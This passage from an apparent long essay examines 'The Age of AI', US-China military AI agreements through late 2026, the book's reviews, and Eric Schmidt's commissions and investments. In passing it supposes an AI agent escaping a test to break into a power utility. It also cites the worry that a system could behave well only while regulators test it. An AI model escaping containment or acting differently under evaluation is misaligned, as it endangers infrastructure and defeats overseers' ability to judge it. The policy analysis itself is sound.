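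1. Each company able to train new models sets up a group to study the human and geopolitical consequences of its work.
2. The president and Congress appoint a commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and intelligence. It proposes mandatory safeguards, including continuous assessment of the computing power needed to train large models and stress tests for extreme risks before release.
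3. Presidents Biden and Xi meet privately. Each explains how he sees the risks, what his country is doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it keeps its companies from exporting dangers.
4. The two leaders create an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists and other experts, who speak for themselves and not for their governments.
5. Scientists from other countries that are building large models join the discussion, along with members of national commissions.
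6. Governments with advanced AI programmes open formal negotiations on an international framework and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

Kissinger and Allison wanted the two presidents to meet while the United States was still working out its own rules, so the order is not strict. They were more precise about who should meet than about what to ban, and their essay never names an AI weapon that both sides should give up.

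It also rejects the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global body to control AI, arguing that great powers will not subordinate their sovereignty, but ends by proposing an international agency. The two positions are compatible if the agency resembles the existing nuclear one, which checks what states do with their own material, rather than the 1946 plan, which would have taken the weapons away. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a country's records, and an AI agency would need something comparable to measure.

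Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to government talks on AI. American officials had been planning for such a meeting before the essay came out, so the timing is weak evidence that the essay had any influence. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a way to manage technological risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China seemed to value the talks more as a way to support the wider relationship, much as it had valued talks on climate.

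### Objections to AI arms control

Because AI is dual-use, a general limit on the technology would restrict a vast amount of harmless work, most of it in the private sector. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, Allison concedes that companies decide which models to train and which risks to accept, and he calls proposals to nationalise them "sheer fantasy" in the United States. Unless there is a catastrophe, he expects Washington to have no more success in limiting AI than it had with social media.

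The civilian uses of AI rule out a treaty on the technology as a whole, but states can still agree on rules for particular uses, including military ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, leaves the dual-use chemical industry in business and sends inspectors to civilian plants. A president can also make promises about what the armed forces will do with AI without controlling the companies that develop it.

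Compliance with those rules may be hard to check. Chemical inspectors can test substances, but a command that lets a weapon fire without approval may be a few lines of code, which its owner can remove before an inspection and restore afterwards. Chips and data centres are easier to find, and computing power, which Kissinger and Allison wanted the American commission to monitor, is the most measurable part of their plan. It puts a rough limit on the size of the models a country can train, but does not show whether a model is used for military or civilian purposes.

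The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years. This is a reason to start AI arms control with measures that a state has reason to keep anyway. In Allison's Cold War example, the United States developed electronic locks that prevented anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the president's authorisation, and it had an interest in the Soviet Union fitting equivalent locks. The Soviet Union also had an interest in controlling its own weapons, so neither needed much proof that the other would want to fit them. Tests that find dangerous behaviour in a military AI system before its owner deploys it could work in the same way.

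The last objection is political, because Washington wants Beijing's cooperation on AI safety while trying to slow Beijing's progress in AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September 2026 summit, Chinese state media and commentators said the United States had sought talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that it would tighten its controls regardless. The United States did announce new chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. The restrictions also covered data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power.

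Allison answers those who call such talks a "fool's errand" by pointing to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each saw the other as a mortal threat and still found common interests. Each would have liked to be the only nuclear power but preferred two to several, so they shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and its allies also restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc throughout the years of arms control, so an embargo does not make agreement impossible.

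The comparison is less convincing on the spread of AI. Chinese companies publish powerful open-weight models, and China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026, according to Asia Times. A state whose second choice was a world with two AI powers would not do this. The chip controls may also make verification harder. If China replaces American chips with its own, foreign governments lose sales records that could have helped them estimate its computing power.

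### What the United States and China have agreed

Biden and Xi made the first joint statement on military AI in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments included the point in their published summaries of the meeting, which makes it harder for either to deny. The statement has no legal force, and neither side can verify the other's compliance because neither will open its nuclear command system to the other. It also leaves out the systems used to warn a president of an attack, so a human could still act on a false warning from software.

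Donald Trump returned to the White House two months later. During his visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, as a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed in a statement on gov.cn. The two sides took this further during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists eight points of consensus. Under the seventh, the two countries would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to the Chinese text, the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

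The American text matches this in substance but uses different terms. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet referred to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two sides had agreed to use that term for AI. The Chinese list uses only the ordinary term, artificial intelligence. When asked about the difference, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American wording and that the parties could discuss the matter further (Xinhua, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, 2026). Since Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, the disagreement may not affect what the channel covers.

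US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear which incidents would count.

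The published terms do not make the channel legally binding, and neither government can be sure that the other will report every incident. The channel could still be valuable. If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped a test and broke into an American power utility, Washington would have to decide whether this was an accident or an attack. An early warning from Beijing would be some evidence of an accident, especially if it included technical details that American engineers could check. The same applies if an American system gets into a Chinese network. The difficulty is getting the other government to answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

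Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but its exact scope is uncertain. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes Bessent applying the rule first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A strike on a single vehicle might come under the first version but not the second. The report relies on Bessent's account and quotes no Chinese official.

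According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. As described, the understanding is a spoken political commitment with no means of verification.

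The word "involved" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a human approves each target, supervises a system and stops it if something goes wrong, or only switches it on. In the satellite crisis described earlier, the commanders took part in the decision by authorising their software in advance, so both states could honour the Shenzhen understanding and still end up in a war that neither intended. A rule that required a person to approve each strike would prevent this, but it would sacrifice the speed that makes automation attractive to commanders.

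### The book's tasks and current practice

| Task in the book | What existed by early December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Three Trump–Xi meetings in 2026, a fourth expected in December, and a dialogue on AI | A fixed schedule that would survive a quarrel |
| Comparing doctrines | Plans to exchange practices for testing models | Any public comparison of military doctrines for AI |
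| Reviewing nuclear command | A US review that Congress ordered in December 2021 | A mutual commitment by nuclear states |
| Lengthening decision time | An agreed incident channel and a planned military memorandum | An agreement on launch procedures or warning time |
| Human responsibility | The 2024 statement on nuclear use and the 2026 understanding on military AI | Definitions, legal force and verification |
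| Limiting the spread of military AI | US controls on advanced chips | A joint US–Chinese effort |

Governments have done most where promises require them to give up little. The one review of nuclear command in the table is a poor example of the book's influence, since Congress passed the law within weeks of publication and campaigners had already been calling for such a review. Published statements and news reports on the 2024 and 2026 agreements contain no sign that officials took the idea from *The Age of AI* or from the Foreign Affairs essay. The governments had their own motives. Bessent spoke of preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last (ABC News, *China and the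 US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

The United States has moved furthest from the book's plan on the spread of AI. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher imagined the major AI powers considering together how to keep military AI from others, as the nuclear powers had done with the bomb. Washington has instead aimed its main controls at China, the country whose help such an effort would need most. After Shenzhen, Bessent justified this by arguing that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He saw no conflict with the understanding on human involvement, which he said had "nothing to do with competition".

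## The reviews, and the book's influence in Washington

Reviews of *The Age of AI* ranged from warm to contemptuous. The friendlier reviewers mostly treated it as an introduction to AI for people in public life. The most hostile were at least as interested in the authors' ties to the technology industry and the Pentagon as in the book itself.

### A warning and a primer

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had worked on nuclear policy in government, called the book "fascinating" in Project Syndicate. He read it as arguing that AI already affects daily life and will challenge the primacy human reason has had since the Enlightenment. Krishna, in *A robot didn't write this review*, found the book both alarming and reassuring, and admired the chapter on network platforms.

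Military reviewers judged the book by its usefulness to officers. Glenn (2023), reviewing it for the US Army War College in *The Age of AI and Our Human Future*, recommended it as a "short, effective primer" but warned that readers who already knew the field would find little new. Major Donald Williams of the US Air Force, writing in the Air and Space Power Journal, liked its challenge to conventional ideas about technology but not its use of history. The book cites the spread of monotheism in the ancient world to show that people's whole picture of reality can change. Williams objected that this does not show that AI differs from every earlier technology, and suggested automatic weapons as another that profoundly changed how people behave. The comparison with monotheism may even weaken the book's case, since a precedent makes AI less exceptional.

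### Was the book too thin?

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, was so unmoved by the book that he had a program write part of his New York Times review. He pasted his opening paragraphs into Sudowrite, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-3. One attempt got stuck in a loop and another turned into a list of technology companies, but the program then produced several fluent paragraphs that called the book "bold" and predicted it would become the standard guide. The program did not have the book's text, so its praise was based only on what a review might contain.

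Roose himself thought the authors covered too much and were "puzzlingly vague" in their recommendations. For instance, they propose restricting the use of AI to develop biological weapons, but don't explain how this restriction would work or who might stand in the way. The education blogger Tony (2021), in *New Book*, reprinted the review and agreed with it. Publishers Weekly called the book "stolid and unimaginative" and complained that it kept returning to AlphaZero and halicin.

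John Sutherlin, a political scientist, reviewed *The Age of AI* in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* and advised readers to treat it as a policy briefing to avoid disappointment. He found it poorly researched and saw little use in beginning chapters with Descartes, Spinoza and Kant. He also thought it would have been more relevant 15 years earlier, which is hard to accept because its main examples date from 2017 to 2020. His complaint about the research is fairer, since the book makes AlphaZero's chess sound more alien, and halicin's discovery more mysterious, than the scientists' own papers do.

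### Did it serve the technology industry?

Roose wondered why the book existed. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, argued in The American Prospect (2021) that it was a companion to Schmidt's work in Washington and gave him a chance to promote the industry's agenda.

Whittaker and Suchman accused "The Age of AI" of relentlessly presenting AI as inevitable, and quoted its statement that nobody can "uninvent" it. Roose, by contrast, praised the book for avoiding "A.I. fatalism", the belief that people are powerless to change the technology's course, and quoted its view that humans can "shape it with our values". The text supports both readings, because it treats AI's arrival as certain but its direction as open. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher did the same in their Wall Street Journal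 essay, which according to MIT News called AI's advance inevitable and asked for a government-run commission to help shape it.

Roose was thinking of technologists who believe nobody can steer AI, while Whittaker and Suchman meant people who want to refuse some uses of it. By 2021 several American cities had banned their police from using facial recognition. *The Age of AI* warns that attempts to halt AI would "merely cede the future" to braver people, but a city can give up one use of AI without halting AI development.

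The lawyer Marc Rotenberg also called the book deterministic, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo’s Telescope*. He quoted its statement that failing to use an AI that outperforms people at a task "may appear increasingly as perverse or even negligent". He left out a phrase about using the AI at least as an adjunct to human efforts, which Doug Henwood included in The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*. With that phrase, the sentence could mean merely that a doctor ought to consult a program that is better at finding tumours, which is much easier to defend than letting the program decide alone. Henwood agreed with Rotenberg that the book was deterministic. He also thought Kissinger's earlier scepticism had mostly vanished from it, though he noticed occasional gloom. The fear of automated retaliation in the security chapter is one example.

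Whittaker and Suchman also saw "product placement" in the book. They listed eight examples from Google or companies it owns, including AlphaZero, Google Translate and the protein-structure program AlphaFold, while the book mentions Microsoft for its racist chatbot Tay and Facebook for its flawed content moderation. The list is accurate, but AlphaZero and AlphaFold would belong in any survey of the period, and Kissinger had already used Tay in his 2018 essay. Whittaker and Suchman could have added that halicin came from MIT, where Huttenlocher is a dean.

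The reviewers are right about some of the book's omissions but overstate others. They found no mention of climate change, and the examples they list suggest that the book mentions energy when DeepMind's software saves it in data centres. They also found little on labour, such as the use of AI to control workers at Uber and Amazon. The book does discuss bias, though Rotenberg thought it played the problem down. He quoted its observation that bias "is not limited to AI", which it illustrates with a medical device that overestimates blood oxygen in dark-skinned patients. In The Wall Street Journal the same month, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher called concerns about biased decisions in medicine, policing, hiring and loans "well-founded", before moving on to what they considered more fundamental.

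Whittaker and Suchman summed up the book's message as "Regulation is dangerous". That summary fits poorly with the book's proposal to license AI systems that have shown their proficiency, and with its view that AI speech should not have the protection given to democratic debate. Rotenberg objected that licensing might be too weak, because a clever system could behave well only while regulators were testing it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Schmidt warned of much the same danger in his TIME essay four years later.

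The charge fits what Schmidt said elsewhere better than it fits the book. Fortune (2023) reported his view that early government regulation is "always written in a restrictive way" and that he would prefer an agreement among the main companies. Five months later Kissinger and Allison called for mandatory safeguards, so Kissinger and Schmidt did not agree on regulation.

### The commission that Schmidt chaired

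Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president. Schmidt chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reports that the 15 commissioners included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon. Winters works for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that sued the commission and obtained a court order opening its meetings and records.

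The final report came out in March 2021, eight months before the book. In its *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wanted $40 billion a year for AI research and expected hundreds of billions in wider federal spending to follow. *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (Peterson, 2021) breaks down the $40 billion. Civilian research spending would double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022. The Defense Department's AI research budget would rise from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion by 2025.

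NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that well-tested ones could comply with the laws of war if a human commander authorised their use. The commission trusted American procedures to ensure this but saw little evidence that rivals had equally strict ones. The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021) quotes the commission's prediction that Russian or Chinese commitments to a ban "likely would be empty ones".

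On nuclear weapons the commission did want commitments. It asked the United States to declare publicly that only humans can authorise their use and to seek the same declaration from Russia and China, although nobody could verify it. It justified this by calling the situation "a classic prisoner's dilemma", but in a real prisoner's dilemma such promises would be worthless. Suppose two states can each show restraint (R) or automate (A), and u(x, y) is what a state gets when it chooses x and its rival chooses y. In a prisoner's dilemma

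u(A, R) > u(R, R) and u(A, A) > u(R, A)

so each state does better by automating whatever the other does. The commission was actually describing states that would automate nuclear launch mainly for fear that their rivals had done so. In that case

u(R, R) > u(A, R) but u(A, A) > u(R, A)

and a state that believes its rival's promise has a reason to keep its own. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Autonomous weapons on the battlefield are closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because a force that reacts at once has an advantage over one that waits for approval. This makes it reasonable to seek unverified promises about nuclear launch and distrust them about drones. The commission conceded in a footnote that a promise would not help with leaders who automate because they trust machines more than their own officers.

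The same chapter recommends talks with Russia and China, research into verification, and technical barriers to the spread of autonomous weapons. Much of the book's arms control programme was therefore already in a government report that Schmidt had overseen.

### A private successor

On 5 October 2021, four weeks before the book came out, Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy organisation. He and his wife funded it through a foundation of theirs. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) names a board that included Work, the former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy, the former deputy national security adviser Nadia Schadlow and Mac Thornberry, a Republican who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee. Ylli Bajraktari, who had been the commission's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive.

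Schmidt modelled SCSP on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller conceived and Kissinger directed. From 1956 to 1961, it brought together leaders from government, business and universities to study the problems the United States would face over the next 10 to 15 years. According to the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which ran the project, it produced six specialised reports and a book for the general public that sold more than 400,000 copies. Whittaker and Suchman noted that Kissinger had used the project to argue for a vast expansion of military spending, and thought Schmidt was trying to repeat it with China in place of the Soviet Union.

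SCSP openly acknowledges its debt to the older project. SCSP's *What We Do* quotes that project's warning that a nation without its own purpose will be "engulfed in events shaped by others". Kissinger similarly warned in his statement for the launch in 2021 that, without urgent action, "our destiny will be shaped for us".

SCSP wants the United States to win the economic and technological competition by 2030 and calls the years from 2025 "the critical window". Its AI Expo in Washington in June 2025 brought technology companies together with the government agencies that might buy from them. A reporter for Fortune (2025) who attended thought the event presented Schmidt's worldview, in which AI, business, geopolitics and defence are connected.

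### Sullivan's speech and the chip controls

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a change in policy towards China at SCSP's summit on 16 September 2022. The United States had tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its rivals in certain key technologies, but Sullivan said it must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

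Sullivan congratulated SCSP on its newly released report, but this does not show that SCSP persuaded him. William Reinsch, a trade expert, wrote in CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag* that he had predicted the shift several weeks before the speech. He warned that the shift could hurt the American companies whose export revenue pays for innovation. The new rules included tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, which Schmidt's commission, NSCAI, had recommended. But the administration went further than NSCAI, which had set a target of staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

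### Schmidt's investments

In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while chairing NSCAI, without disclosing the investments publicly. Its main example was Beacon, which uses AI to manage freight. A spokesperson for Schmidt told CNBC that he had followed all the rules. Senator Warren (2022) then wrote to the defense secretary that Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest", because the commission's recommendations could direct public money to him and his business partners.

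Warren also cited Protocol's reporting on Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, which had invested in Rebellion Defense and Duality Technologies. The Air Force selected Rebellion for contracts with a ceiling of $950 million, and Duality won contracts with the Pentagon's research agency while Schmidt chaired the commission. Warren acknowledged that Schmidt had disclosed the Beacon investment to the government, and her letter mostly consists of questions, such as whether the Pentagon had granted him a waiver or told him to step back from any decision. The letter shows that he could profit from what he recommended, but not that he broke a rule or that profit was his motive.

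### Whose influence was it?

Officials who publicly praised this work tended to praise the institutions rather than the book. Sullivan spoke at an NSCAI event in July 2021, before the book came out, and did not mention it in his 2022 speech. In *Chairman Gallagher's Virtual Remarks*, Gallagher (2023), then chair of the House committee on China, said he was always impressed by SCSP's work.

Schmidt's links to the government through people and money are well documented. Winters relays a Politico report that Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, indirectly paid the salaries of some staff at the White House science office. The payments gave Schmidt access to people who make policy, but they don't show that those people decided anything differently as a result.

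Adopted proposals are better evidence, and nearly all of those come from the commission. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* reports its former spokesperson's count of 19 recommendations in the 2021 defence act, which became law ten months before the book was published. The larger proposals in the final report had mixed results, and most had other supporters:

| NSCAI's proposal | What followed | Other likely causes |
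|---|---|---|
| About $35 billion to revive American chipmaking | $52 billion for chips in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | Congress had approved the programme, without the money, before the report; a chip shortage was disrupting car production |
| Civilian AI research spending of $32 billion by 2026 | A request from Biden for $1.7 billion for 2022 | Congress had already set up a smaller programme |
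| A new National Technology Foundation | A technology directorate in the existing National Science Foundation | Senator Chuck Schumer's bill to expand that foundation |
| A declaration that only humans can authorise nuclear use | A similar commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and the 2024 statement with China | This was already US policy |

Both Schmidt and his critics have reasons to exaggerate his influence. Schmidt said the commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion", and Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* argues that he and his proxies played a major role in the chips law. A smaller sum is easier to attribute to the commission. According to Warren's letter, the Senate's version of the 2023 defence act set aside an extra $75 million to implement NSCAI's recommendations. That is less than 0.2% of the $40 billion a year the commission wanted.

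NSCAI therefore had a real but limited effect on policy, and SCSP let NSCAI's members continue the same programme. The book may have helped by making the ideas respectable to readers who would not read a 750-page government report, but such influence is hard to detect. There is no comparable evidence linking the book to a law or a budget.

### Restraint and American leadership

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher asked rival powers to agree on limits, while the two institutions Schmidt led wanted the United States to win. The authors saw no contradiction between these aims. NSCAI argued that the United States should lead international efforts to reduce the risks of military AI because of its technical expertise and military strength. SCSP's *Remembering Dr. Henry A. Kissinger* describes his legacy as a mixture of seeking "strategic advantage" and "mitigating risks". Kissinger's career fits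 that description, since he argued for a military build-up in the 1950s and helped negotiate limits on missile launchers in 1972.

But the nuclear history gives little support for taking a large lead first and negotiating afterwards. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 and agreed to limits in 1972 only after it had roughly caught up in missiles. A state that is far behind has reason to suspect that an agreement will keep it there. A lead can still provide bargaining power if the leading state is willing to trade some of it away, for instance by relaxing chip controls in return for inspections, but Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" leaves little room for such a trade.

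The two aims conflict even more in Schmidt's later *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that a state far enough ahead in AI gives its rivals a reason to attack.
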